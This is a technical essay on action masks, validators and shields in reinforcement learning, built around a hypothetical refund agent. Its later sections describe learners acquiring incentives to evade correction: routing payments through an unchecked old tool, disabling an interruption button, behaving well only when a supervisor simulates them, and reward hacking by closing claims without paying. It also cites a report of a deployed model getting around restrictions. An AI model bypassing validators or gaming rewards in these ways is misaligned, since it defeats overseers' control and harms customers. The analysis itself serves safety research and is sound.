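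Masking doesn't distort on-policy training the way recording a filter's replacement actions does, because the mask is part of the policy. It either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The agent therefore chooses its actions from an ordinary policy, and Huang and Ontañón conclude that the masked gradient is the correct gradient for that policy. In the example, if all three permitted actions bring the same return, their gradients average to zero for every logit, so the policy doesn't drift.

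A mask needs a list of actions to check. A game supplies one, but a language model writes its actions as text, and no validator can check every possible sentence in advance. *VAM* (2026) describes a substitute for language models that play chess, which lists the permitted moves in the prompt. The model can still write a move that isn't on the list, in which case it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. This substitute is a blocking validator with a rejection penalty, and it becomes equivalent to a mask only as the penalty grows without limit.

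### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources and carry them to its base, earning 1 point for each harvest and 1 for each delivery. An action had eight parts, including which unit to command, what it should do and in which direction. Usually only two units could take orders, so an agent that picked a square at random would find one with probability 2/16 on the smallest map (4 by 4 squares) and 2/576 on the largest (24 by 24).

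Huang and Ontañón trained each agent with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four runs per setting. Some agents had a mask, while the rest had none and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The last column of the table gives the masked agents' return after the mask was removed.

| Map | Mask | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 1 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 33.5 |
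| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 1 fell into the inaction trap again, making no invalid choices of unit and harvesting nothing. A penalty of 0.01 eventually did as well as masking there. On the larger maps, no penalty gave an average return above 1. Setting the penalty to zero didn't help either, so the size of the penalty can't be the whole problem. Agents without the mask rarely came across a valid action, whereas masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 percent of the training time on every map.

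Without the mask, the agents lost about a sixth of their return on the smallest map and more than half on the two largest. On the 16 × 16 map, they tried to command a nonexistent unit about 165 times per game, out of at most 200 steps. They had evidently learned what to do with a unit but often hadn't learned how to find one.

The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so a masked agent could still order a worker to do something impossible. This affects how to read the last column, because the masked agents had some practice with invalid actions. An agent trained under a complete mask gets no such practice and may perform worse without the mask.

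### Valid-action suppression

Unmasked agents start slowly partly because they search at random. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found another cause. When an agent learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, it also becomes less likely to take that action where it will need it.

Early in training, the refund agent seldom asks the supervisor, so nearly every claim it sees lacks an approval. Its attempts to pay 240 fail, and training makes that payment less likely. But the same network handles all claims, and approved claims look almost the same to it as unapproved ones. Training therefore also lowers the probability of paying 240 after approval, perhaps before the agent has seen any approved claims.

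Their theorem concerns an action a and a state s\* in which a is valid, but which the agent hasn't reached yet. It assumes that the n actions start with equal probability in s\*. It also assumes that each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, φ(s), with separate weights for each action. Two conditions must hold until the agent reaches s\*:

- In every state the agent visits, a is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin.
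- The features of s\* overlap with those of the visited states, so that φ(s\*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0, where c(s) is the probability of a in s times the size of its negative advantage.

Each update then lowers the logit of a in s\* by the learning rate times the quantity in the second condition. If K is the sum of these reductions so far, then

π(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) ÷ n

The proof uses the fact that the changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero. When the logit for a falls, the other logits rise by the same total amount, so the sum of the exponentials in the softmax can't fall below its starting value, while the term for a is multiplied by e^(−K).

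With 10 actions, action a starts with a probability of 0.1. Once the cumulative suppression K reaches 5, that probability is at most 0.0067 ÷ 10, or about 0.0007. At that level, the agent would try the action on average once in about 1,500 visits to s\*.

The bound is exponential in K, not in training time. Each reduction is proportional to the current probability of action a in the visited states, so the reductions shrink as the agent stops trying a there. Zabounidis and colleagues describe suppression as growing exponentially with training steps, which is a stronger claim than their formula supports.

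Trainers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, which sets a floor on the probability. The floor is exp(−r ÷ (β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. With r = 1 and the µRTS experiment's values of β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the floor is e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero and so gives no protection. A much larger bonus would raise the floor but also make the agent act more randomly everywhere.

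In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the agent can descend a staircase only when it is standing on one and has killed eight monsters on that floor. When descending was possible, unmasked agents initially chose it with probability 1/43, or 0.023. That probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. For masked agents, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The game ignores invalid actions without penalizing them. Training can therefore suppress an action without a rejection penalty, because wasting a step is already worse than the alternatives.

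The unmasked agents did recover. After a billion frames, those with the strongest network scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents, and on a simpler version of Craftax they scored slightly higher than the masked ones. The main harm was delay, but with a fixed training budget and rare approvals, the recovery might come too late.

Suppression may also help explain why Yu's office agents largely stopped making permitted transfers after training on rejected ones. The theorem doesn't cover that training, which used pairs of attempts and a different update. But a network trained to make one kind of transfer less likely could easily make a similar kind less likely too.

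### A logit that nobody trained

Masking prevents suppression by removing the gradient that causes it. The agent then gets no training signal about an action in the states where the rules forbid it.

If training in the four-action example moves the logits of the permitted actions from 1, 1 and 1 to 3, 0 and 0, the masked action a₂ still has its original logit of 1. With the mask, the agent picks a₀, the action with the highest logit, 91 percent of the time. Without the mask, it picks a₀ 81 percent of the time and the forbidden action 11 percent, more often than either of the other permitted actions. Over ten such unmasked decisions, it has a 69 percent chance of picking a₂ at least once.

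*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) derives the same vanishing gradient and points out that training lowers the score of a permitted action that turned out badly, but never the score of a forbidden one. If the refund agent asks the supervisor and is refused, asking becomes less likely, while the forbidden payment's score does not change. The agent therefore still needs the mask after training.

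In a real network, training in other states moves the forbidden action's logit. This can make things worse by raising the logit, which is the reverse of suppression. A masked refund agent pays 240 only on approved claims, where it earns the full reward, so every update to that action is likely to raise its logit. Since approved and unapproved claims share most of their features, the logit rises on unapproved claims too, where only the mask hides the increase.

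Measurements by Zabounidis and colleagues fit this account. In agents trained with a mask, the network's internal features for states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or more with those for states where it was invalid. Without the true mask, the strongest masked agent's score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9, roughly the score for dying without a single achievement. In an easy task with doors and corridors, removing the mask cut the masked agents' scores from nearly perfect to between 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1.

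### Masks that leave one action

Masking removes the most training signal when it leaves only one action. The agent then takes that action with probability 1 whatever its weights are, so the policy gradient for that step is zero. If the company's rules allowed only the identity check at the start of a claim, the agent would make the check every time, but the gradient from that step would never make it more likely to do so without the mask.

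Liu tested such a mask in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (September 2026). The agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps by pushing left or right. During training, the software turned the agent's habits into rules. Once the agent had chosen the same push at least 8 times in one type of situation, and in at least 70 percent of such cases, the mask removed the other push from then on. The mask determined the action in 37 to 74 percent of training steps, and none of those steps contributed to the policy gradient.

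Over eight runs, agents trained without the mask averaged 327.0. Agents trained with it averaged 271.6 with the rules in force and 225.1 when Liu switched the rules off. Scores varied too much between runs for these averages to be conclusive. With the rules off, five of the eight agents trained with the mask scored lower than the agent trained without it on the same random seed, and three scored higher, with differences ranging from −379 to +234. In one run, the rules lowered the agent's score from 486.4 to 96.1.

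These were habits rather than safety rules, and the procedure made them self-confirming. On average, 68 percent of the observations behind the final rules came from steps on which the mask had made the choice, and the software never withdrew a rule it had adopted. A validator with fixed, written rules doesn't have this flaw, but rules learned from an agent's behaviour may have it, particularly if the agent can't act against them and so never produces the evidence that would refute them. The zero gradient applies to any mask because it follows from arithmetic alone.

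### Penalties for actions the agent never took

Since the validator knows which actions it has removed, the trainer could penalize each of them without letting the agent try any. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a version of the game Snake where two snakes compete for apples and can win by cutting each other off. At each crossing, the shield calculated the lowest achievable risk of a collision for every corridor and blocked the corridors where that risk was above 1 percent.

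They trained four agents with deep Q-learning. One had no shield, and another had a shield but got no information about blocked actions. The other two had shields and received −100 for every blocked action, whether or not they would have chosen it. One of these two had a lenient shield that blocked only actions with a risk above 50 percent. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

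| Training | Wins without shield | Reward without shield | Wins with shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| Strict shield, penalties | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| Lenient shield, penalties | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost because of a collision. They differed only when the shield was off, where the agent that had been given no information about the blocked actions did worst. Adding penalties under the strict shield removed about half of its deficit. The order was similar in a second set of experiments with a more cautious agent. Those penalties markedly reduced collisions once the shield was removed, but the agent trained without a shield still had the fewest.

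Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were less effective for training than real collisions because the shield acts early. It blocks a corridor that may lead to a crash several moves later, so the agent has difficulty learning to connect the penalty with the danger. Another possible reason is that the shielded agents had never been in the dangerous positions that follow a wrong turn, so they had no practice at escaping them.

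Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had more success with their drone, perhaps because their penalty grew with the size of each correction and so gave the learner a direction to adjust in.

There are still reasons to train agents with a shield. The unshielded snake learned about collisions by colliding, which a hard constraint forbids, and it still failed to win 130 of its 1,000 games. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that had to cross a grid with slippery ground and lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until the end of training.

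### Training the policy behind the mask

The agent can also act with the mask while training updates the raw policy, which is the network's probabilities before masking. The simplest version uses the raw probabilities in the gradient. In the four-action example, choosing any permitted action then changes the logit of the forbidden action a₂ by −0.25 times the advantage, so the logit falls after a good result and rises after a bad one. With an accurate baseline, the advantages average zero, so these changes cancel and training doesn't reliably lower the logit.

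*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It derives the difference between the two gradients and argues that the simple version trains the masked and the raw policy at the same time. It also proposes an off-policy method that corrects for the fact that the masked policy chose the actions. In its µRTS experiments, this method did better than the others even after the mask was removed.

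The correction multiplies each update by the valid mass, which is the share of the raw policy's probability that falls on permitted actions. If a₂ has a raw probability of 0.25, the valid mass is 0.75. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (2026), a paper on optical networks, warns that nothing in this method keeps the valid mass from shrinking. As it approaches zero, so do the updates, and training becomes unstable. The paper adds a loss that counteracts the decline once the policy is no better than chance at telling permitted from forbidden actions.

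Lassoued and colleagues propose a more direct loss, equal to a constant times the total raw probability of the forbidden actions. It uses the validator's verdict on every action in every state, so the agent learns even from forbidden actions it never proposed. They recommend it only for stable constraints. An agent that schedules factory jobs should learn that a job's steps have a fixed order, but gains nothing from learning that a machine is broken today. Similarly, the refund agent should learn to verify before paying, but not that the supervisor is on holiday.

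The paper doesn't report how its agent performs without the mask. The loss is also likely to cause valid-action suppression, because it lowers an action's logit wherever the rules forbid that action, and this is what causes the suppression in a network with shared features.

### Learning to predict the verdict

Zabounidis and colleagues avoid this conflict by separating knowledge of the rules from the choice of action. Their method, feasibility classification, keeps the mask during training and adds a small classifier for each action. The classifier predicts from the network's features whether the action is valid in the current state, and the validator's verdicts serve as the correct answers. Training minimises

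total loss = policy loss + λ × classification loss

The classifiers have their own final weights, so a prediction of "invalid" doesn't directly lower the action's logit in the policy. But they share the earlier layers with the policy, which forces the network to develop features that distinguish valid from invalid states. The correlation between the features of valid and invalid states fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. After training, if the validator isn't available, the software masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

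If the classifier wrongly rules out using the staircase, the agent can't finish the game, but wrongly ruling out an action the agent would never choose has no effect. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weight each action by how much a wrong prediction would change the policy. Under its own predicted mask, the strongest network scored 43.2 with this weighting and 21.2 with a standard, unweighted loss.

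The table gives the Craftax scores for three kinds of network, averaged over four runs.

| Network | Trained without mask | Trained with mask, tested without the true mask | Classifier, true mask | Classifier, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no memory | 26.9 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 43.9 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

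Without the true mask, the classifier agents did about as well as agents that had never had one, at 43.2 compared with 43.9 for the strongest network. However, the unmasked agents tried invalid actions throughout training, while the classifier agents never took one. This difference is what matters for a hard constraint, because it means an agent could learn the rules without breaking them during training.

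The predicted mask is still less reliable than a validator. Zabounidis and colleagues report an accuracy of 99 percent. If that figure is for individual verdicts, a mask over 43 actions would have about one wrong verdict every two or three steps, although most would concern actions the agent wasn't going to take. The classifier will also learn to accept any violation that the validator misses, and it won't reject an underpayment. The method also needs an exact validator during training. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by learning the mask and the policy together from limited feedback, but the early masks let some forbidden actions through.

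### When the validator can be removed

A trained agent's mask is perhaps too easy to remove. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a software library for masked training, applies the mask automatically during learning but makes it optional afterwards, so the agent runs without a mask if a developer forgets to supply one.

Researchers disagree on whether a trained agent still needs its validator. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows discarding the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it as a monitor if the policy has no safety guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues conclude from the Snake results that the shield must stay on.

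A policy that is optimal with a mask may still need it. Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce performance, but their proof covers the agent and the filter together. Two policies with the same preferences among permitted actions behave the same way under a mask, so they get the same scores, even if one of them would choose the forbidden action every time the mask was off.

If the states are few enough to list and the agent always takes its most likely action, developers can run that action through the validator for every state the agent might reach. If every action passes, the validator won't reject anything the agent does unless someone retrains it, so it is no longer needed. This check is feasible for a small grid world, but not for a language model that reads whatever customers write.

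Testing on a sample of cases can't replace such a check. No finite number of clean claims can show that the risk is zero, and the result would hold only for claims like those tested.

Developers can also drop a mask if breaking the rule does no harm. Without the mask, µRTS and Craftax still refused invalid actions, so the agents lost only time and points. But if the refund agent's validator is the only check between a proposal and the bank, removing it lets forbidden payments go out.

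The validator therefore has to stay where a hard constraint protects something and no exhaustive check is possible. Running it takes very little computation for the refund agent, because the program reads a few fields of a record. Other validators can take much longer. The Snake shield took less than a second to look ahead up to 17 moves, but more than ten seconds on average for horizons close to 30, which is too long for a fast-moving robot.

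Even with a permanent validator, developers benefit from knowing how much the agent depends on it, because the validator might fail or a new payment tool might bypass it. They can count rejections when a validator blocks actions, but a masked agent's count is always zero. Instead, they can calculate the valid mass, the share of probability the raw policy puts on permitted actions, at every step without letting the agent act on that policy. If the mask failed, a refund agent with a valid mass of 99.9 percent would make about one forbidden choice per thousand decisions, compared with 400 for an agent at 60 percent.

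## When the agent has a reason to avoid being corrected

A refund agent's rejections can fall to zero because it stops proposing forbidden payments or because it makes them somewhere the validator doesn't check. The rejection count alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Which behavior the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm and on how much of the system the validator covers.

### Three routes to one refund

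Suppose the company rewards the agent for speed. Paying a verified customer 240 at once, without approval, would earn the agent a reward of 10, but the validator blocks the payment and the agent earns 0. Asking the supervisor first and then paying earns 6, because it takes longer. The company also has an old payment tool that nobody connected to the validator. Switching to it reduces the reward by 1, so an unapproved payment made there earns 9.

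| Route | If nothing were blocked | Validator on the main tool only | Validator on both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the unapproved payment | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the supervisor, then pay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Switch tools, then propose the unapproved payment | 9 | 9 | −1 |

A learner that ignores the validator ranks the routes as if nothing were blocked. It values the unapproved payment at 10 through the main tool and 9 through the other, so it doesn't switch tools. It proposes the payment through the main tool on every claim and earns 0 each time, whether the validator covers only that tool or both. A reward maximiser ranks the routes by the reward it receives. It switches tools if the validator covers only the main one, and asks the supervisor if the validator covers both.

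This example contains no rejection penalty. Blocking alone makes the old tool the best route, as long as switching costs less than 4.

Words such as "reason" and "incentive" describe the training here, not a state of mind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By that definition, the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. A refund agent that switches tools need not have any view of the validator, since training may simply have reinforced the attempts that switched.

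### Decision processes with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which learners respond to interventions and how. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent draws an action from π(a | s) and the environment carries it out. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function that can change the action first:

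probability that a is carried out in state s = P_A(a | π, s)

For a validator that replaces every rejected proposal with "stop", P_A is 0 for a forbidden action and π(a | s) for a permitted action other than "stop". For "stop", P_A is the agent's own probability of stopping plus the total probability of all forbidden actions. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who simulates the agent elsewhere, or inspects its network's activations, before letting it continue.

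Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. A learner has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer towards states where the modifications constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from oversight. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that avoid the modification at the current step. A policy can do this by looking harmless to an overseer who inspects the network, but also by choosing actions that don't trigger the constraint. For the refund agent, choosing such actions means obeying the rule.

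### Four training objectives

In an ordinary decision process, several common training objectives lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives can lead to different best policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation searches for the policy with the highest total reward and uses no other information. Evolution strategies, for example, try variants of a policy and move towards those that score better. The validator is part of the environment, so the optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward with the validator in place.

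The other objectives use Q(s, a), the expected return from carrying out action a in state s and continuing from there:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

They differ in the next action, a′:

- Bellman optimality, the basis of Q-learning, takes the action with the highest Q in s′.
- The virtual policy value draws a′ from the agent's policy, before any modification.
- The empirical policy value uses the action carried out in s′, after any modification.

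P_A doesn't appear in the first two versions, so their solutions are the same as if the validator didn't exist. The empirical version accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one, because Q(s, a) is the value of a when it is executed unmodified.

| Objective | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | yes | yes |
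| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |

Of the four, only reward maximisation has a policy incentive, so it is the only one that can learn the refund rules from being blocked. It also has the state incentive to use the old tool, so none of the four learns to comply without also having an incentive to escape correction.

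The empirical policy value does worst on the refund claim. Suppose the agent first opens a tool and then chooses a payment. In the main tool, it will propose the unapproved payment, which it values at 10. The validator will stop that payment, so opening the main tool is worth 0. Opening the old tool is worth 9, so the agent switches to it. If the validator covers both tools, the agent opens the main one, proposes the unapproved payment and earns 0, although asking would have earned 6.

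This objective may not have a solution. In a counterexample by Langlois and Everitt, the environment replaces an action only when the policy chooses it with certainty. The action looks best until the agent is certain to choose it, and then another looks better, so no policy is stable.

Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, later criticised part of this analysis in *Discovering Agents*. Langlois and Everitt had inferred the incentives from causal diagrams, but the later paper shows that one diagram can fit systems with different incentives. It treats such diagrams as reliable only if the workings of the environment don't respond to other parts of the system. A validator with fixed rules meets that condition, but one whose designers rewrite the rules after watching the agent may not. The criticism doesn't affect the results about which policy solves which objective, because those follow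 from the equations.

### A supervisor that runs a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four objectives in a small environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In either setting, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In 10 percent of episodes, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

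The table shows the policies that emerged in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the payoffs.

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

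An agent that behaved well in both places would have averaged a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy beat that by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt therefore argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because their constant failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. A refund agent that keeps proposing unapproved payments gives a similar warning, but customers would still not have received their refunds.

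They also used two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the first, the agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal, and halfway along there is a 50 percent chance that an interruption will freeze it for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed it. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal gives a small reward, but afterwards 90 percent of the agent's actions are random. Here Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it.

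An agent that ignores modifications therefore does so whatever their source. A refund agent that ignores its validator in this way will also ignore a faulty tool that garbles its commands.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignored the off switch, so that explanation fails. Which action the algorithm records does matter. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning that Leike and colleagues also tested, ignored the interruption only after they changed their code to record the action carried out instead of the one proposed. If Q-learning records proposals, a blocked payment is an action that earns 0, so the agent learns to prefer the old tool, which earns 9.

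### When a forbidden action never goes through

Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorems require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. A validator that always blocks forbidden actions never lets the agent carry them out, so the theorems don't apply, and Q-learning can lose its indifference to the validator.

In the refund example, suppose Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table, records executed actions, and starts every estimate at 0. The unapproved payment never goes through on the main tool, so its estimate stays at 0. The estimate for asking rises to 6, and the estimate for switching tools rises to 9 because the payment goes through on the old tool, so Q-learning switches tools, as a reward maximiser would. If the estimates start at 20 instead, the one for the blocked payment stays at 20 and the agent proposes that payment forever. The agent's behaviour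 therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value. The outcome is harder to predict with a neural network, because payments through the old tool would also influence its estimate for the same payment on the main tool.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), had already seen that constant interruption can prevent convergence. They keep the probability that an interruption takes effect below 1 during learning and let it rise towards 1. For example, the probability can be 1 − c ÷ log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, about 7 percent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant lowers that share, but the proof requires forbidden actions to keep getting through indefinitely, and a hard constraint doesn't allow any.

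The missing experience could come from a simulator. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation, and a test copy of the payment system would be enough for the refund agent. With Q-learning, the agent could then learn that the unapproved payment is worth 10 without any money leaving the account, but it would also keep proposing that payment on every real claim.

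Orseau and Armstrong wanted that outcome. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the aim as learning a policy that would collect rewards optimally if no interruption ever happened again. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching them from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and carries it in, so going outside averages only 0.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owners would prefer it to ignore the shutdowns and keep going out. The refund company wants the opposite, because its rules are permanent and the agent is supposed to learn them.

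### Where language models fall

Langlois and Everitt do not classify policy-gradient training, the usual kind for language models. They tried REINFORCE, its basic form, in one extra experiment with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa settled on the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best two actions and averaged −0.54. They note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the others and leave a precise explanation to future work.

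With an ordinary validator and a single decision, if training pairs each proposal with the return that followed, the average policy-gradient update points towards a higher expected return, including the effect of any blocking. This is exact if the response to a proposal depends only on the state and the proposal, as it does with V(s, a). That condition fails in the three-action experiment, where the environment responds to the policy's probabilities, and it also fails when a supervisor simulates the whole policy.

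A language model that trains on its own proposals, with a validator judging them one at a time, therefore belongs with the reward maximisers and has both incentives. This is an inference, not a published theorem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* supports one step of the inference, because treating the filter as part of the environment leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. But its theory covers only methods that follow directly from the policy gradient, and excludes PPO. Group-relative training also rescales rewards, and any gradient method can settle on a policy that is only locally best. The most direct evidence comes from a much smaller system, a policy-gradient agent called A2C, which learned to press the button in the corridor experiment by Leike and colleagues.

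Training can reinforce a way of avoiding correction only after the agent has tried it. Suppose that in four attempts the agent proposes the blocked payment once, asks the supervisor twice and switches tools once. The rewards are 0, 6, 6 and 9, and the advantages are −1.61, +0.23, +0.23 and +1.15, so training reinforces each switch five times as strongly as each request to the supervisor. If the agent never switches, and instead proposes the blocked payment twice and asks twice, the advantages are −1 and +1, and training favours asking. A language model that can read a list of its tools may find the old tool sooner than an agent that explores at random.

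### The dispute over penalising interventions

The experiments with drones and pendulums showed that penalties can make agents propose fewer forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives a proof for a setting in which an intervention ends the episode. If every intervention carries a penalty and the agent always has an action that won't trigger one, no optimal policy ever triggers an intervention.

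Critics can accept that proof and still object that an agent using the old tool also never triggers an intervention. The proposition guarantees that the interventions stop, but only complete coverage guarantees that the forbidden payments stop too.

Penalties also influence learners that would otherwise ignore a validator. In another environment from Leike and colleagues, the agent is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, although Rainbow had ignored the off switch. Rainbow responded to the supervisor because the supervisor changed its reward, which every learner responds to, whereas the off switch changed its actions.

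Defenders of penalties can reply that the penalty doesn't make escape attractive. With the validator on the main tool only, asking is worth 6 and switching is worth 9 whatever the size of the rejection penalty, because neither route leads to a rejection. The remedy is to connect the old tool to the validator or forbid switching to it. Training can also discourage escape directly. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on human feedback about its actions in a version of the off-switch environment. After 50 queries to the human, the agent's preferred route never included the button in 100 repeated trials.

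The critics' best answer is that even compliant agents get rejected sometimes. Suppose switching to the old tool lowers the agent's reward by 5, so an unapproved payment made that way earns 5, while asking for approval earns 6. Suppose also that the validator wrongly rejects 10 percent of approved payments, each at a penalty of L. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1L, or 5.4 − 0.1L, on average. Asking is still better if there is no penalty, but a penalty above 4 makes switching better, so in this example the penalty does create the reason to escape.

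Designers can also forbid only the ways of avoiding correction that they know about. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. Fixed rules aren't open to quite the same attack, but an agent can still get around a limit on payment size by paying in instalments.

Designers should therefore make sure the validator checks every route to the bank before they set the size of the penalty. If it does, the penalty can't push the agent toward an unchecked route, though it can still teach the agent not to act. If some routes may be unchecked, a large penalty is risky until the designers know how often the validator rejects acceptable payments.

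Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its deployed model Claude sometimes gets around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. The report does not show that penalties caused this, and the same kind of behaviour can arise without a penalty in the three-route example.

When rejections fall, a company can check whether the agent is bypassing the validator by comparing the bank's record of payments with the validator's log. Any payment in the bank's record that has no verdict in the log bypassed the validator.

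## Why passing the validator can part from reaching the goal

Comparing the bank's records with the validator's log can't find payments that passed the validator and were still wrong.

Such payments are possible because the rules state necessary but not sufficient conditions for a proper refund. If the rules are sound and the records complete, the validator will accept every proper refund, but it can also accept improper ones.

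### Rewarding acceptance alone

Suppose the refund agent earns 1 for every claim it closes without a rejection, and the validator rejects only payments. Say it wrongly rejects 5 percent of approved payments of 240, because clerks forget to enter some approvals, and 1 percent of payments of 100, because some identity checks go unrecorded. On a claim for 240, the correct refund then earns 0.95 on average, paying 100 earns 0.99, and closing the claim at once without paying earns 1. This differs from the inaction trap, where the agent has failed to find a better policy, because closing the claim at once is the best policy under this reward and further training brings the agent closer to it.

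A reward of 0.1 for each accepted action does no better. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that verifies, asks, pays and stops earns about 0.34 in total, while an agent that rereads the claim record forever earns 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.

The company could add a rule that the agent may close a claim only when its payments equal the sum owed. Acceptance would then nearly amount to success, but only if the "sum owed" field is right. Even mathematical proof checkers have this weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of validator errors, points out that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and others that nobody could prove.

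### Different errors, different repairs

The company has to know which kind of accepted error has occurred before it can choose between repairing the validator and changing the rules or the reward. To find out, it can give a careful person the written rules and all the facts, and ask whether they would reject the action. If they would, the validator missed a violation. Otherwise, the error is a compliant failure.

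Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction between verifier error and specification error, and they describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues that shows why it matters. A language model was trained to write medical answers, which a second model judged against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet judges who compared the answers without the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts, so specification error remained even after better judging had fixed the verifier error.

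### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when a measured reward can part from the intended one. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

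In the refund example, let J₁ be acceptance and J₂ be full payment. Switching from the correct refund to closing the claim raises acceptance from 0.95 to 1 and lowers full payment from 0.95 to 0, so the pair is hackable.

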